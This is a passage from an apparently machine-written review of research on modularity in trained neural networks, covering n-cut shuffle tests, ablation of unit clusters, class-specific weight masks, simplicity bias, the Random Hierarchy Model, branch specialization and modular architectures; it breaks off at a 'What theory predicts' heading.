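After pruning, the networks trained without regularization had 90.9% test accuracy and those trained with dropout had 90.5%. The images, layout and accuracy were almost the same for both sets, yet all the networks in one set passed and all those in the other failed. Whether CIFAR-10 produces modular networks therefore depends on the training recipe. These results also confirm that low accuracy was not the main problem in the greyscale experiments, because a network can classify about nine in ten images correctly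 and still be less modular than its shuffled copies.

Starting weights can affect structural modularity more than the images do. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags before training. They multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and between units with the same tag by 4.6, then trained the network as usual. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and pruned, this lowered the average n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. Networks trained on the same digits can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in structural modularity. The method worked much worse in convolutional networks. None of the small ones passed after pruning, and none of the VGG networks passed at all.

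### Networks trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues also examined six pretrained ImageNet networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, three ResNets and Inception-V3, which was designed with parallel branches. They compared each network with 100 shuffled copies. Five of the networks had a lower n-cut than all of their copies, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its copies.

The differences were consistent but mostly small. The networks' n-cuts were about 1% to 7% lower than the averages for their shuffled copies. In ResNet-34, about 52.7% of a typical group's connection weight led out of the group, compared with 53.1% after shuffling. The test could detect such a small gap because the copies had almost identical n-cuts.

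Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but copies with shuffled weights averaged 2.94. Shuffling doesn't change the network's layout, so nearly all of this apparent modularity comes from the branches its designers built.

Unpruned VGG networks usually failed on CIFAR-10, while both VGG networks passed on ImageNet. These experiments can't establish that harder images make networks more modular, because the ImageNet networks also differed in size and training recipe, and there was only one of each. A proper test would be to train the same layout with the same recipe on both datasets, several times each.

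### What the groups do

A group of strongly connected units may have no distinct role. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes a first test of this on a single Fashion-MNIST network trained with dropout. The researchers divided the network into ten modules, split each module by layer, and disabled one piece at a time. They counted a piece as important only if it contained at least 5% of its layer's units and disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The drop also had to be larger than the drop from disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some pieces met this standard, but many were too small or had a statistically detectable effect that was negligible in practice.

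They also disabled pairs of important pieces in different layers. If one piece no longer mattered once the other was gone, they inferred that information passed between the two. By this test, the pieces of one module seemed to send information to each other. However, a piece can also stop mattering because removing the first one left little accuracy to lose.

Hod and colleagues ran a larger study on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. The table gives two measures for groups based on the weights of the whole network. The first is the Fisher statistic (0.98 by chance), which rises if unusually many groups stand out. The second is the effect measure (1 by chance), which describes the typical group.

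| Network | Drop in overall accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | Not reported |

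In the first row, the two numbers for overall accuracy agree. Many groups did unusually heavy damage when removed, and an effect measure of 1.12 corresponds to about 28% more damage than random groups do. In the CIFAR-10 row they disagree, since 0.68 corresponds to only about half the damage of random groups. The two ImageNet networks also differ. A typical group is more important than random ones in VGG-16 and slightly less important in ResNet-18. Both networks learned from the same dataset, so the images alone can't explain the difference.

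The third column shows whether removing a group harms some classes much more than others. In every row, the typical group was less selective than random units, partly because removing a group can't do very uneven damage if it does little damage overall. But that doesn't explain the fully connected MNIST networks, where removing the typical group did more damage than removing random units and spread it more evenly across the digits, so these groups were evidently not detectors for single digits.

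The CIFAR-10 networks are a partial exception. Their Fisher statistic of 2.12 means that unusually many groups were highly selective for class, even though the typical group was much less selective than random ones. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups respond to shared features of the input but not to particular classes. This is reasonable for most of the networks but does not account for the highly selective groups in the CIFAR-10 networks.

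Their evidence for shared features comes from the last column, the group's response to a single artificial image. When the researchers grouped units by weights, the typical group's advantage over random groups was small or absent in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and somewhat clearer in the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet. The advantage was much larger in CIFAR-10 networks when they grouped units by the correlation of their activity, with effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38, or roughly twice the response of random groups. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect a single image to excite units whose activity rises and falls together.

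Hod and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularization. The effect measure for importance rose from 0.68 to 1.03, so removing a typical group now did slightly more damage than removing random units. They had expected these networks to contain less redundant information, which would explain the change. But in Filan and colleagues' experiments, VGG networks trained without regularization had failed the shuffle test by a wide margin. Training without regularization gave a worse structural score but more important groups, so n-cut can't substitute for a measure of functional modularity.

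### Weights that serve a single class

Csordás and colleagues looked for class-specific parts of CIFAR-10 networks by learning masks over individual weights. They first trained a control mask on all ten classes. They then trained ten more masks, each leaving out one class, so that weights needed only for that class would tend to drop out. They kept the control mask on the output layer so the network could still predict the missing class.

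In a simple network with four convolutional layers and dropout, removing the weights for one class lowered accuracy on that class by 47 to 67 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 66% to about 2% on cats and from 90% to about 42% on automobiles. No other class lost more than about one point. Removing the weights for cats left accuracy on frogs intact, and vice versa, which is a double dissociation.

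The drops were smaller without dropout, between 28 and 47 percentage points. They were larger in ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy, where accuracy on automobiles fell from 97% to about 1%. As with n-cut, the size of the result depended on the network's architecture and how it was trained.

The mistakes that followed were much more consistent. The simple network labeled most of the newly misclassified automobiles as trucks and most of the newly misclassified cats as dogs. It mainly mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. ResNet-110 and the simple network without dropout made the same kinds of mistake. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these relations between classes come mostly from the data. These mistakes are the best evidence in these studies of structure that comes from the images, but they show which classes look alike,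 not how a network divides its work.

The masks are fairly reproducible. When the researchers trained two masks for the same pair of classes in the same network, the weights in both masks made up about 93% of all the weights in either. But the method probably exaggerates how much a network relies on class-specific weights. When the images include no cats, the answer "cat" is always wrong, so training rewards a mask for suppressing that answer as well as for dropping unneeded weights. With cats missing, accuracy on dogs rose by 11 points because the network mistook fewer dogs for cats. The removed weights matter for recognising cats, but some may have had other uses too.

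In other experiments, Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task share more weights. They caution that the CIFAR-10 findings assume a network with enough capacity.

### Why the groups and the masks disagree

Hod and colleagues found that most groups of units were not specific to a class, while Csordás and colleagues found weights that seemed to serve just one class. Both results can be correct. Suppose again that one unit carries a + b and another carries a − b, where a is evidence for a cat and b is evidence for a ship. Removing either unit impairs recognition of both classes, but removing the two weights that bring a into the units impairs only recognition of cats. Masking weights can therefore reveal a separation that no grouping of units would.

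The two methods also search differently. Clustering groups the units without using class labels, and Hod and colleagues then removed a group from only one layer at a time. A mask is trained on images chosen by class and can remove weights from many layers at once. It may therefore find class-specific parts that clustering misses, even if those parts consist of whole units. A minority of the groups in the CIFAR-10 VGG networks were class-selective, which suggests that some class-specific parts do consist of whole units.

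Neither study applied both methods to the same network, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. One could find out by training masks that switch off whole channels instead of single weights. If these masks still removed the network's ability to recognize cats without harming other classes, the main reason for the disagreement would be that clustering ignores the labels. If they harmed many classes, the main reason would be that different classes use the same channels through different weights.

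## Does a simple classification task contain parts that a network could separate?

If a network trained on small images has weak modules or none, the reason may be that its task has no parts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that interpretability researchers tend to match functions to pieces of a network and seldom analyse the problem the network has to solve. For example, knowing that a cash register adds numbers narrows down what to look for inside it.

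Classifiers of digits and thumbnail photographs arguably have nothing to separate, because the network performs the same task on every image and so never needs different parts for different jobs. All the classes can share features. A closed loop helps to identify a 0, 6, 8 or 9, so a separate set of detectors for each digit would be wasteful. Training doesn't require an intermediate result, such as the number of strokes, because the error depends only on the final class scores. The only labelled parts of the task are the classes, which are alternative answers rather than steps towards one. This would explain why Hod and colleagues found that most groups of units weren't specific to a class.

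The argument fits MNIST fairly well. Experiments with artificial tasks and natural photographs contradict most of its premises.

### How much work the images require

Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, classifies about 91% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with about 98% for fully connected networks with four hidden layers. The hidden layers therefore add only about seven percentage points, which leaves little for any internal division of labour to achieve. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the same kind of fully connected network reached only about 42%, while VGG networks reached up to 91% on the colour version, so a better-designed network can improve accuracy much more on these photographs.

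Datasets can also be compared by *intrinsic dimension*, the number of variables needed to describe how the images differ. If photographs of a clock differ only in the positions of its two hands, which move independently, the intrinsic dimension is two, even if each photograph has thousands of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. This works because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance when the dimension is higher. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours in a plane and about 8,000 times as many in 13 dimensions.

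| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Best accuracy as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) | 3,072 | 11–23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 88.55% |

The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. By this measure, ImageNet varies in about three to four times as many ways as MNIST, although its images have 192 times as many pixel values.

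To test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning, Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds. They varied 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of the generator's inputs. The more inputs varied, the more examples a network needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference.

These estimates are uncertain. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a different method, based on diffusion models, and put MNIST's intrinsic dimension at about 97. Shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels lowered this to about 30. Pope and colleagues also tried three other estimators, one of which gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-10. They preferred their own estimator because it came closest to the expected answer on generated images with ten free inputs, but its estimates are too low when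 the dimension is high. When they added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, it estimated only between 136 and 197. Its figure for ImageNet could therefore be much too low.

Intrinsic dimension is a rough guide to how many examples a network will need. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, yet it was clearly harder to classify. Even an exact figure wouldn't settle whether a task has parts that a network could separate. Images of random pixels vary in as many ways as possible but contain nothing to separate. Reading the clock involves only two dimensions, but it splits into reading the hour hand and reading the minute hand.

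### Networks that ignore half of the image

A network may not use everything in a richer image. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs into single images. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either the digit or the photograph is enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, a standard convolutional network, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

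The researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network on the stacked images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks relied on, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. The networks did no better than guessing when the digit was replaced, but their output scores hardly changed when the vehicle photograph was replaced, so they had learned to classify the images by the digit and ignore the vehicle.

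This is an extreme case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions. Shah and colleagues showed that this bias can reduce accuracy. In their artificial dataset, one variable separated the classes with a single cut but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other variables could separate the classes perfectly, but only with six cuts, because the two classes alternated in seven bands. Small fully connected networks used only the simple variable and stopped at about 95% accuracy on new data. When the researchers removed that variable, the networks learned to use the others and reached 100%.

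Telling a 0 from a 1 is unusually easy, but the bias also appears with all ten classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes an experiment that paired each digit with one CIFAR-10 class during training and broke the pairing in the test. The network still relied mainly on the digits, although the labels were those of the photographs. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an extra training term reduced the bias on a similar ten-class dataset. The term rewards a network for being able to reconstruct its features from its outputs.

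A researcher who searched the networks of Shah and colleagues for a digit module and a vehicle module would correctly find no vehicle module. This wouldn't show that networks mix together the parts they do use. The two halves of the image are redundant, so the network can ignore one of them. A task such as adding two digits prevents this because the answer depends on both.

Shortcuts may also exist within a single photograph, because a network may need only the easiest of the parts we can see in it. The CIFAR-10 networks that mistook airplanes for birds and ships after losing some of their weights may have been relying partly on blue backgrounds.

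### A single label can hide several levels of structure

Intermediate answers are useful to a classifier in at least one family of tasks. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *Random Hierarchy Model*, an artificial classification task with nested parts. Its inputs are strings of symbols that stand in for low-level image features such as edges.

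A small version has two classes. Each class can become any of three randomly chosen pairs of high-level symbols. Each high-level symbol can then become any of three pairs of middle-level symbols, and each middle-level symbol can become any of three pairs of low-level symbols. A class label therefore expands into two symbols, then four, then eight. The network receives only the eight low-level symbols and the class.

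No pair can stand for two different symbols, so someone who knew the rules could recover the class by repeatedly replacing each pair with the symbol it stands for. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms. This small version can produce 4,374 different inputs. A version with eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol and the same three levels can produce almost 16.8 million.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs roughly this many training examples:

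number of examples ≈ n × m^L

With n classes, m synonyms and L levels, the number of examples needed is n × m^L. For the larger version, this is 8 × 8³, or 4,096, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse. In tests with two levels, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the total number of possible inputs.

The formula follows from a counting argument. Because the rules are random, a given low-level pair appears slightly more often in some classes than in others, and its synonyms follow the same pattern. A network can use this pattern to identify synonyms, but only with enough examples to distinguish the pattern from chance.

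Suppose each level has v symbols, which gives mv possible low-level pairs. At a given position, there are m^L ways to get from a class down to a pair, or about m^L/(mv) for each pair. Random variation in this number makes the pair's frequency differ between classes by about one part in √(m^L/(mv)). Among P training examples, about P/(nmv) belong to a given class and have that pair in that position, so chance shifts the observed frequency by about one part in √(P/(nmv)). The real difference becomes visible once P/(nmv) is larger than m^L/(mv), that is, when P is larger than n × m^L.

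The researchers also tested whether trained networks had learned the synonyms. They swapped low-level pairs for their synonyms and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. From the second layer onwards, the swaps stopped affecting activity at about the training set size needed to learn the task. Deeper layers also became insensitive to swaps of higher-level synonyms. The networks had therefore learned intermediate answers that were not in the training labels.

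However, a task having parts is not enough for a network to learn it. In another version, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that each low-level pair was equally common in every class and therefore gave no clue to the class. The nested structure was still there, but deep networks did little better than guessing in most cases, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn this kind of task from roughly m^L examples (*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, 2026). Their proof covers networks trained one layer at a time, with a layout that matches how the symbols are grouped. Learning from about this many examples may not require the usual training method, which passes errors back through all the layers. *Learn from your own latents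 and not from tokens* (2026) describes earlier work in which a network learned the hierarchy from a similar number of examples without it.

Ren and colleagues also point out that inputs and labels generally don't contain enough information to recover the exact rules. Each layer instead learns a substitute that works just as well for the next layer. Someone looking inside the network for the designers' symbols might therefore not find them, even if the network had learned the whole hierarchy.

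How far this applies to real images is much less clear. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, should require about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But other assumptions would fit as well. Two levels with 30 synonyms, for example, would give 9,000 examples. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that CIFAR-10 has this structure.

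Nested structure in a task also might not appear as modules in the network. Successive layers can handle the levels of the Random Hierarchy Model one after another. Shuffling weights within layers cannot detect a separation between early and late layers, so a network could learn every level of the task and still fail the shuffle test.

### Branches that specialize on their own

A network can sort features into groups even though classes in natural photographs share many of them. The evidence comes from networks with branches, which are sets of units that process the same input in parallel and exchange no information until a later layer joins them.

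AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012, had two branches in its first two layers so that it could run on two graphics cards. Its designers noticed that, in the first layer, one branch had learned mostly black-and-white detectors for edges and stripes, and the other mostly detectors for broad areas of colour. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, when other networks have their early layers split in two, and when the training images are photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

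They found more examples in InceptionV1, whose layers have four branches with filters of different sizes. In one layer, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units were in a branch with 96 of the 480 units. If features landed in branches at random, the probability would be less than one in 10⁸ for the first result and less than one in 10²⁰ for the second.

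These odds rule out chance, but they don't show that branching was the cause. Both branches used 5 by 5 filters, the largest in their layers, and large filters might be better for some features. Voss and colleagues reply that filter size can't be the whole explanation, because the colour units gathered in the 5 by 5 branch of one layer and the curve units in that of a neighbouring layer, even though the two layers had similar features. If size alone explained the grouping, each branch should have contained both. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern was so subtle that they couldn't be confident it was more than noise.

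The most relevant test for ordinary networks used InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between these layers and calculated the main ways the units' connections differed. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white units, and the next seemed to be between fine and coarse detail. This suggests that branches make an existing division easier to see, though the analysis doesn't measure how cleanly the groups separate.

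*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to five later layers. In four of them, the 5 by 5 branch mainly handled features of animals, such as body parts, poses or particular breeds. But the separation was partial. In one of these layers, the branch accounted for only about 40% to 60% of each animal-part feature. The paper also relies on selected examples and doesn't count all the features.

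These networks are divided by kind of visual feature, not by class. Images of cats and trucks both contain colours and curves, so classifying either one depends on several branches. Looking for one module per class would miss this organisation.

### Separate parts for faces and objects

A network may also separate whole kinds of content. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single VGG-16 network to recognise both faces and objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the training images covered more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. The network's design reserved no units for faces. Its early layers served both tasks, but its later layers divided into a part for faces and a part for objects.

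Not every pair of tasks has this effect. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide reports that networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated the two tasks less. Separation therefore depends on the content and demands of the tasks as well as their number. The experiment also differs from ordinary classification, because recognising a person is a different task from naming a kind of object.

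Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found specialized units in a network that was not trained to classify. They trained AlexNet on unlabeled ImageNet photographs to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. They then used a method from brain imaging to select units that responded significantly more to one category than to others. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In an untrained network, 14.6% were selective, but their preferences were weaker and didn't carry over to a second set of images.

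The researchers next switched off each group of selective units throughout the network. They measured the effect with a simple classifier trained on the network's outputs. Before any units were switched off, the classifier's top five guesses included the right ImageNet class 61.5% of the time. Switching off different groups reduced accuracy on different classes. Across the 1,000 classes, the accuracy losses from switching off two different groups had an average correlation of only 0.02, and the correlation for the face and scene groups was −0.21. This is causal evidence that the groups have different functions, though a low correlation alone doesn't show that each group serves only its own category.

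Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, give reasons for caution about treating such groups as modules. They found selective units in all 36 trained networks, while none of 20 untrained networks met the same strict standard. But a unit counts as face-selective even if it responds to everything and only slightly more to faces. The properties of the selected units also depended strongly on the images used to find them. When the researchers removed all the selective units, the remaining ones could still predict activity in the brain's face, body and scene areas, so information about these categories was spread widely. Lado (2025) compared measures of face selectivity in the network of Dobs and colleagues, and describes the link between these measures and behaviour as unclear.

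Prince and colleagues argue that the features a network learns depend on the range of images it receives. ImageNet contains faces, animals, landscapes and lettering, which have little in common visually. MNIST contains only pen strokes, so its images don't divide into such different kinds. CIFAR-10 is probably in between, since its animals and vehicles share edges and colours but differ in their parts.

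### Four readings of a null result

If a researcher finds no modules in a trained network, the task may have no parts, or the network may solve it without using them. Spare capacity may remove any pressure to keep the parts separate. Or the network may have modules that the measure fails to detect. Further experiments can help distinguish these explanations.

The measure is the easiest to check. One can train two networks on unrelated tasks, place them side by side with no connections between them, and treat the pair as a single network. A measure that finds no separation there is faulty. A measure that passes could still miss modules that consist of directions instead of units, so it helps to try other measures on the original network. In the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, for instance, a learned map found a separation that a test on units had missed.

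A researcher can test whether the task has separable parts by building a network from two halves that exchange very little information and comparing its accuracy with that of an undivided network of the same size. If every such division lowers accuracy a lot, the task probably has no parts that a network can handle separately. If a divided network does just as well, the researcher still has to remove each half in turn and check that the resulting errors differ, because on a task as easy as MNIST, each half might learn to read all ten digits.

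When the parts of a task are known, replacing each one shows whether the network uses it. The networks given stacked images gave the same answers when the photographs were replaced with random ones, so they were ignoring the photographs. If changing any part changes the answer, and several well-tested measures still show no separation, the network probably uses all the parts but processes them together.

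Spare capacity might explain the lack of separation. If training does not penalise extra connections in a wide, fully connected layer, there is little pressure to remove those that link unrelated jobs. Training the same layout at many widths, or penalising connections, would test this. If separation appears as the layer is narrowed or the penalty is increased, while accuracy stays high, spare capacity was probably responsible. The test should include intermediate widths, because Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task share more weights, so separation might appear only at those widths.

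On MNIST, a researcher can check the measure, force a division and vary the width, but can't run the swapping test, because nobody has a list of the parts of a handwritten 7.

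## What happens when the task is built from separate parts?

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown parts by building a task from parts they have chosen. They often show a network two images and ask a question that depends on both. Reading each image is then a subtask, a smaller problem whose answer helps solve the whole task. A modular network would read the two images in separate places and combine the results at the end.

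### Adding two digits

Filan and colleagues squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image of the usual size. In one dataset, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the label. In the other, the halves showed random digits and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 gave 5. They made the same two datasets from Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are numbered 0 to 9.

A network can't find the sum from one half of the image. If the left digit is a 7 and the right one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, all ten possible sums are equally likely, so a network that reads only the left half will be right 10% of the time. When the halves match, the network needs only one and can ignore the other, as the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the vehicle photographs.

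Fully connected networks reached about 99% accuracy on matching digits and 92% on sums. On Fashion-MNIST, they reached 93–94% and 71–72%. The lower accuracy on sums is roughly what we would expect from having to read two images correctly. A network that reads each digit with 96% accuracy gets both right about 92% of the time, and one that reads each item of clothing with 85% accuracy gets both right about 72% of the time.

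Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained on sums were more modular than those trained on matching halves. But their n-cuts were no lower, meaning their groups were no better separated, so the difference must have come from the shuffled copies. This is weak evidence that the networks processed the two digits separately. A low n-cut also wouldn't show that one group processed the left digit and another the right, because the score doesn't depend on what the groups do.

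For convolutional networks, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels, like a blue picture laid over a green one. If the digits had been side by side, they would have passed through the same filters, and later steps that discard position would have mixed them. This time, the networks trained on sums were somewhat more modular, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies. But the researchers left the input channels and the final fully connected layers out of the graph, so it couldn't show whether different groups received different images or where the network combined them.

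In two other experiments, training a network to calculate several polynomials at once produced modular structure, but training it on a simple mixture of two datasets had no clear effect.

### How few connections specialization requires

Béna and Goodman built modules into their network, so they didn't have to find them. Each of two modules received its own MNIST digit. The correct answer was the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. For a 4 and an 8 the answer is 4, and for a 4 and a 7 it is 7. Each module has to recognise its own digit, but it needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

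The modules were recurrent, so they could exchange signals over several time steps. Each module had dense internal connections, and the researchers varied the number of connections between modules from one in each direction to every possible connection.

They measured specialization in three ways. Probing trains a new network to identify each digit from the activity of one module. Ablation masks one module and measures how much worse a shared readout becomes at identifying each digit. Correlation measures how similar a module's activity remains when one digit stays the same and the other changes.

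Each method gives a module one score per digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. The module's specialization is the difference between its two scores. For example, suppose a probe identifies the module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time, where chance is 10%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the module's specialization is 0.7.

Structural modularity follows directly from the design. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, the network-science score Q is:

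Q = (1 − p) ÷ (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as those connections are removed. With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. Keeping 69 in each direction gives a Q of 0.4, which researchers would usually consider very modular. Yet the modules specialized only weakly at that level. All three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum.

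An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), gives more exact thresholds. It used modules of 100 units, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Two of its measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these connections remained. A third, based on weight masks, began to rise earlier but increased substantially only below about 11%.

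The likely reason is that even a few connections can carry far more than one bit, because a unit's activity can take many values and the modules exchange signals repeatedly. Nothing in the task discourages sending more information than necessary.

The 2021 study also shows that a probe can easily mislead. A new readout attached to a whole module could identify digits very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random, because the module's activity still contained most of the original image and the readout could do the recognition itself. The researchers therefore passed each module's output through a bottleneck of only five units, which could carry the digit's identity but not much else about the image.

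These measures also treat each module as a whole, so they would miss functions that share units but use separate directions, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, where only 30% of units were specialized. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they looked only at the modules they built and could have missed specialized structures spread across both modules.

### Limited resources and independent parts

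Modules specialized more when they had fewer units or fewer connections between them. When each module received only one digit, the number of connections was decisive, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, some specialization still appeared, but it depended mainly on module size, emerging when one module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

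Limited capacity encourages specialization only if the network has room for all the parts once it divides the work. Béna and Goodman's small modules could handle two digits by taking one each. But Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task share more weights. In one of their experiments, a single network learned a series of tasks, each with the pixels of MNIST digits scrambled in a different way. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used. The last layer had the least capacity, so it filled up first and later tasks had to reuse its weights.

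The parts also have to vary independently. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more strongly correlated, specialization fell, because knowing one digit helped to predict the other. Natural photographs contain many such correlations, such as horses often appearing against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones. Processing the object and the background separately is therefore less useful. Specialization was stronger when the two modules received handwritten letters from different sets, because learning to read one set was less useful for reading the other.

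Measured specialization also depended on how the network produced its output. When each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one module often determined every answer while the other supplied context. This division of labour scored low on the specialization measures because the module that determined the answers could identify both digits.

Specialization also changed while the network processed a single pair of digits. In networks with many connections, specialization fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules started to specialize in the visible digit. A measurement at the final time step can therefore miss a division of labour that existed earlier.

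### Learning the same function twice

To read two digits, a programmer would write one digit reader and use it for both, but a neural network might learn two. Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use separate parts for different functions and whether they reuse the same part when a function is repeated.

For the first test, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and two extra inputs indicated which operation to perform. They then trained a mask for each operation.

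The operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly separated the operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the weights for one operation remained, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation regardless of the instruction. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that it had separated the operations less.

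The second test used two additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. Since the operation and the range of numbers were the same, a single set of hidden weights could have computed both. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after the researchers kept or removed the weights in a mask. Chance accuracy is 1%, because there are 100 possible answers.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
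|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Only the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice. The weights for one sum were useless for the other, and removing them left the other almost intact. A feedforward network can't use the same weights for both sums at once without mixing them up, so the researchers presented one pair at a time. They did the same in a separate test of the LSTM, but it still didn't reuse its weights.

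Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. To reuse one adder, a network would have to learn to route both pairs of numbers to the same place and send each result to the right output, which is apparently harder than learning addition a second time.

The table contains almost perfect double dissociations between two copies of the same function, which complicates the usual reading of such results. A network that passes the same test on two digits may only have separated the left side of the image from the right. Testing whether a network separates different kinds of computation requires a task whose parts need different computations, not just different positions in the image.

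The sums also separated far more easily than the digits in Béna and Goodman's task, even though the adding networks had no built-in modules, perhaps partly because each sum can be computed without the other. In the odd-or-even task, the answer depends on both digits, so training favors communication between the modules, and they easily send more information than the task requires.

### Whether modules find the right parts

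Engineers can give a network modules, but training still has to match the modules to the parts of the task. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tests how well training does this on tasks made up of known rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a code for one of several rules, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the numbers. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules.

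They compared four kinds of network:

| Network | How it chooses modules | Share of experiments in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly specialized | The researchers assign one module to each rule | 61.4% |
| Choice by rule | It learns to choose using only the rule's code | 20.5% |
| Undivided | It has no modules to choose between | 10.8% |
| Free choice | It learns to choose using the numbers and the code | 7.3% |

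Dividing the network correctly clearly helped, but training usually didn't produce that division. In one example with four rules, one module was never active and another handled two rules. The free-choice networks outperformed the undivided ones in 59.6% of experiments, so having modules gave only a small advantage unless the modules matched the rules.

Specialization helped a lot when there were many rules but only a little when there were few. Digit pairs have just two parts, so separating them may improve a network's accuracy so little that training barely favors it.

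Modules can also specialize without becoming independent. Rossigneux and Haroun studied groups of units that compete during training. When training activated only some of the groups, each had to be usable by itself. When all the groups were active, they still specialized but depended on one another. Removing one of these groups could therefore damage functions the others perform.

### What theory predicts

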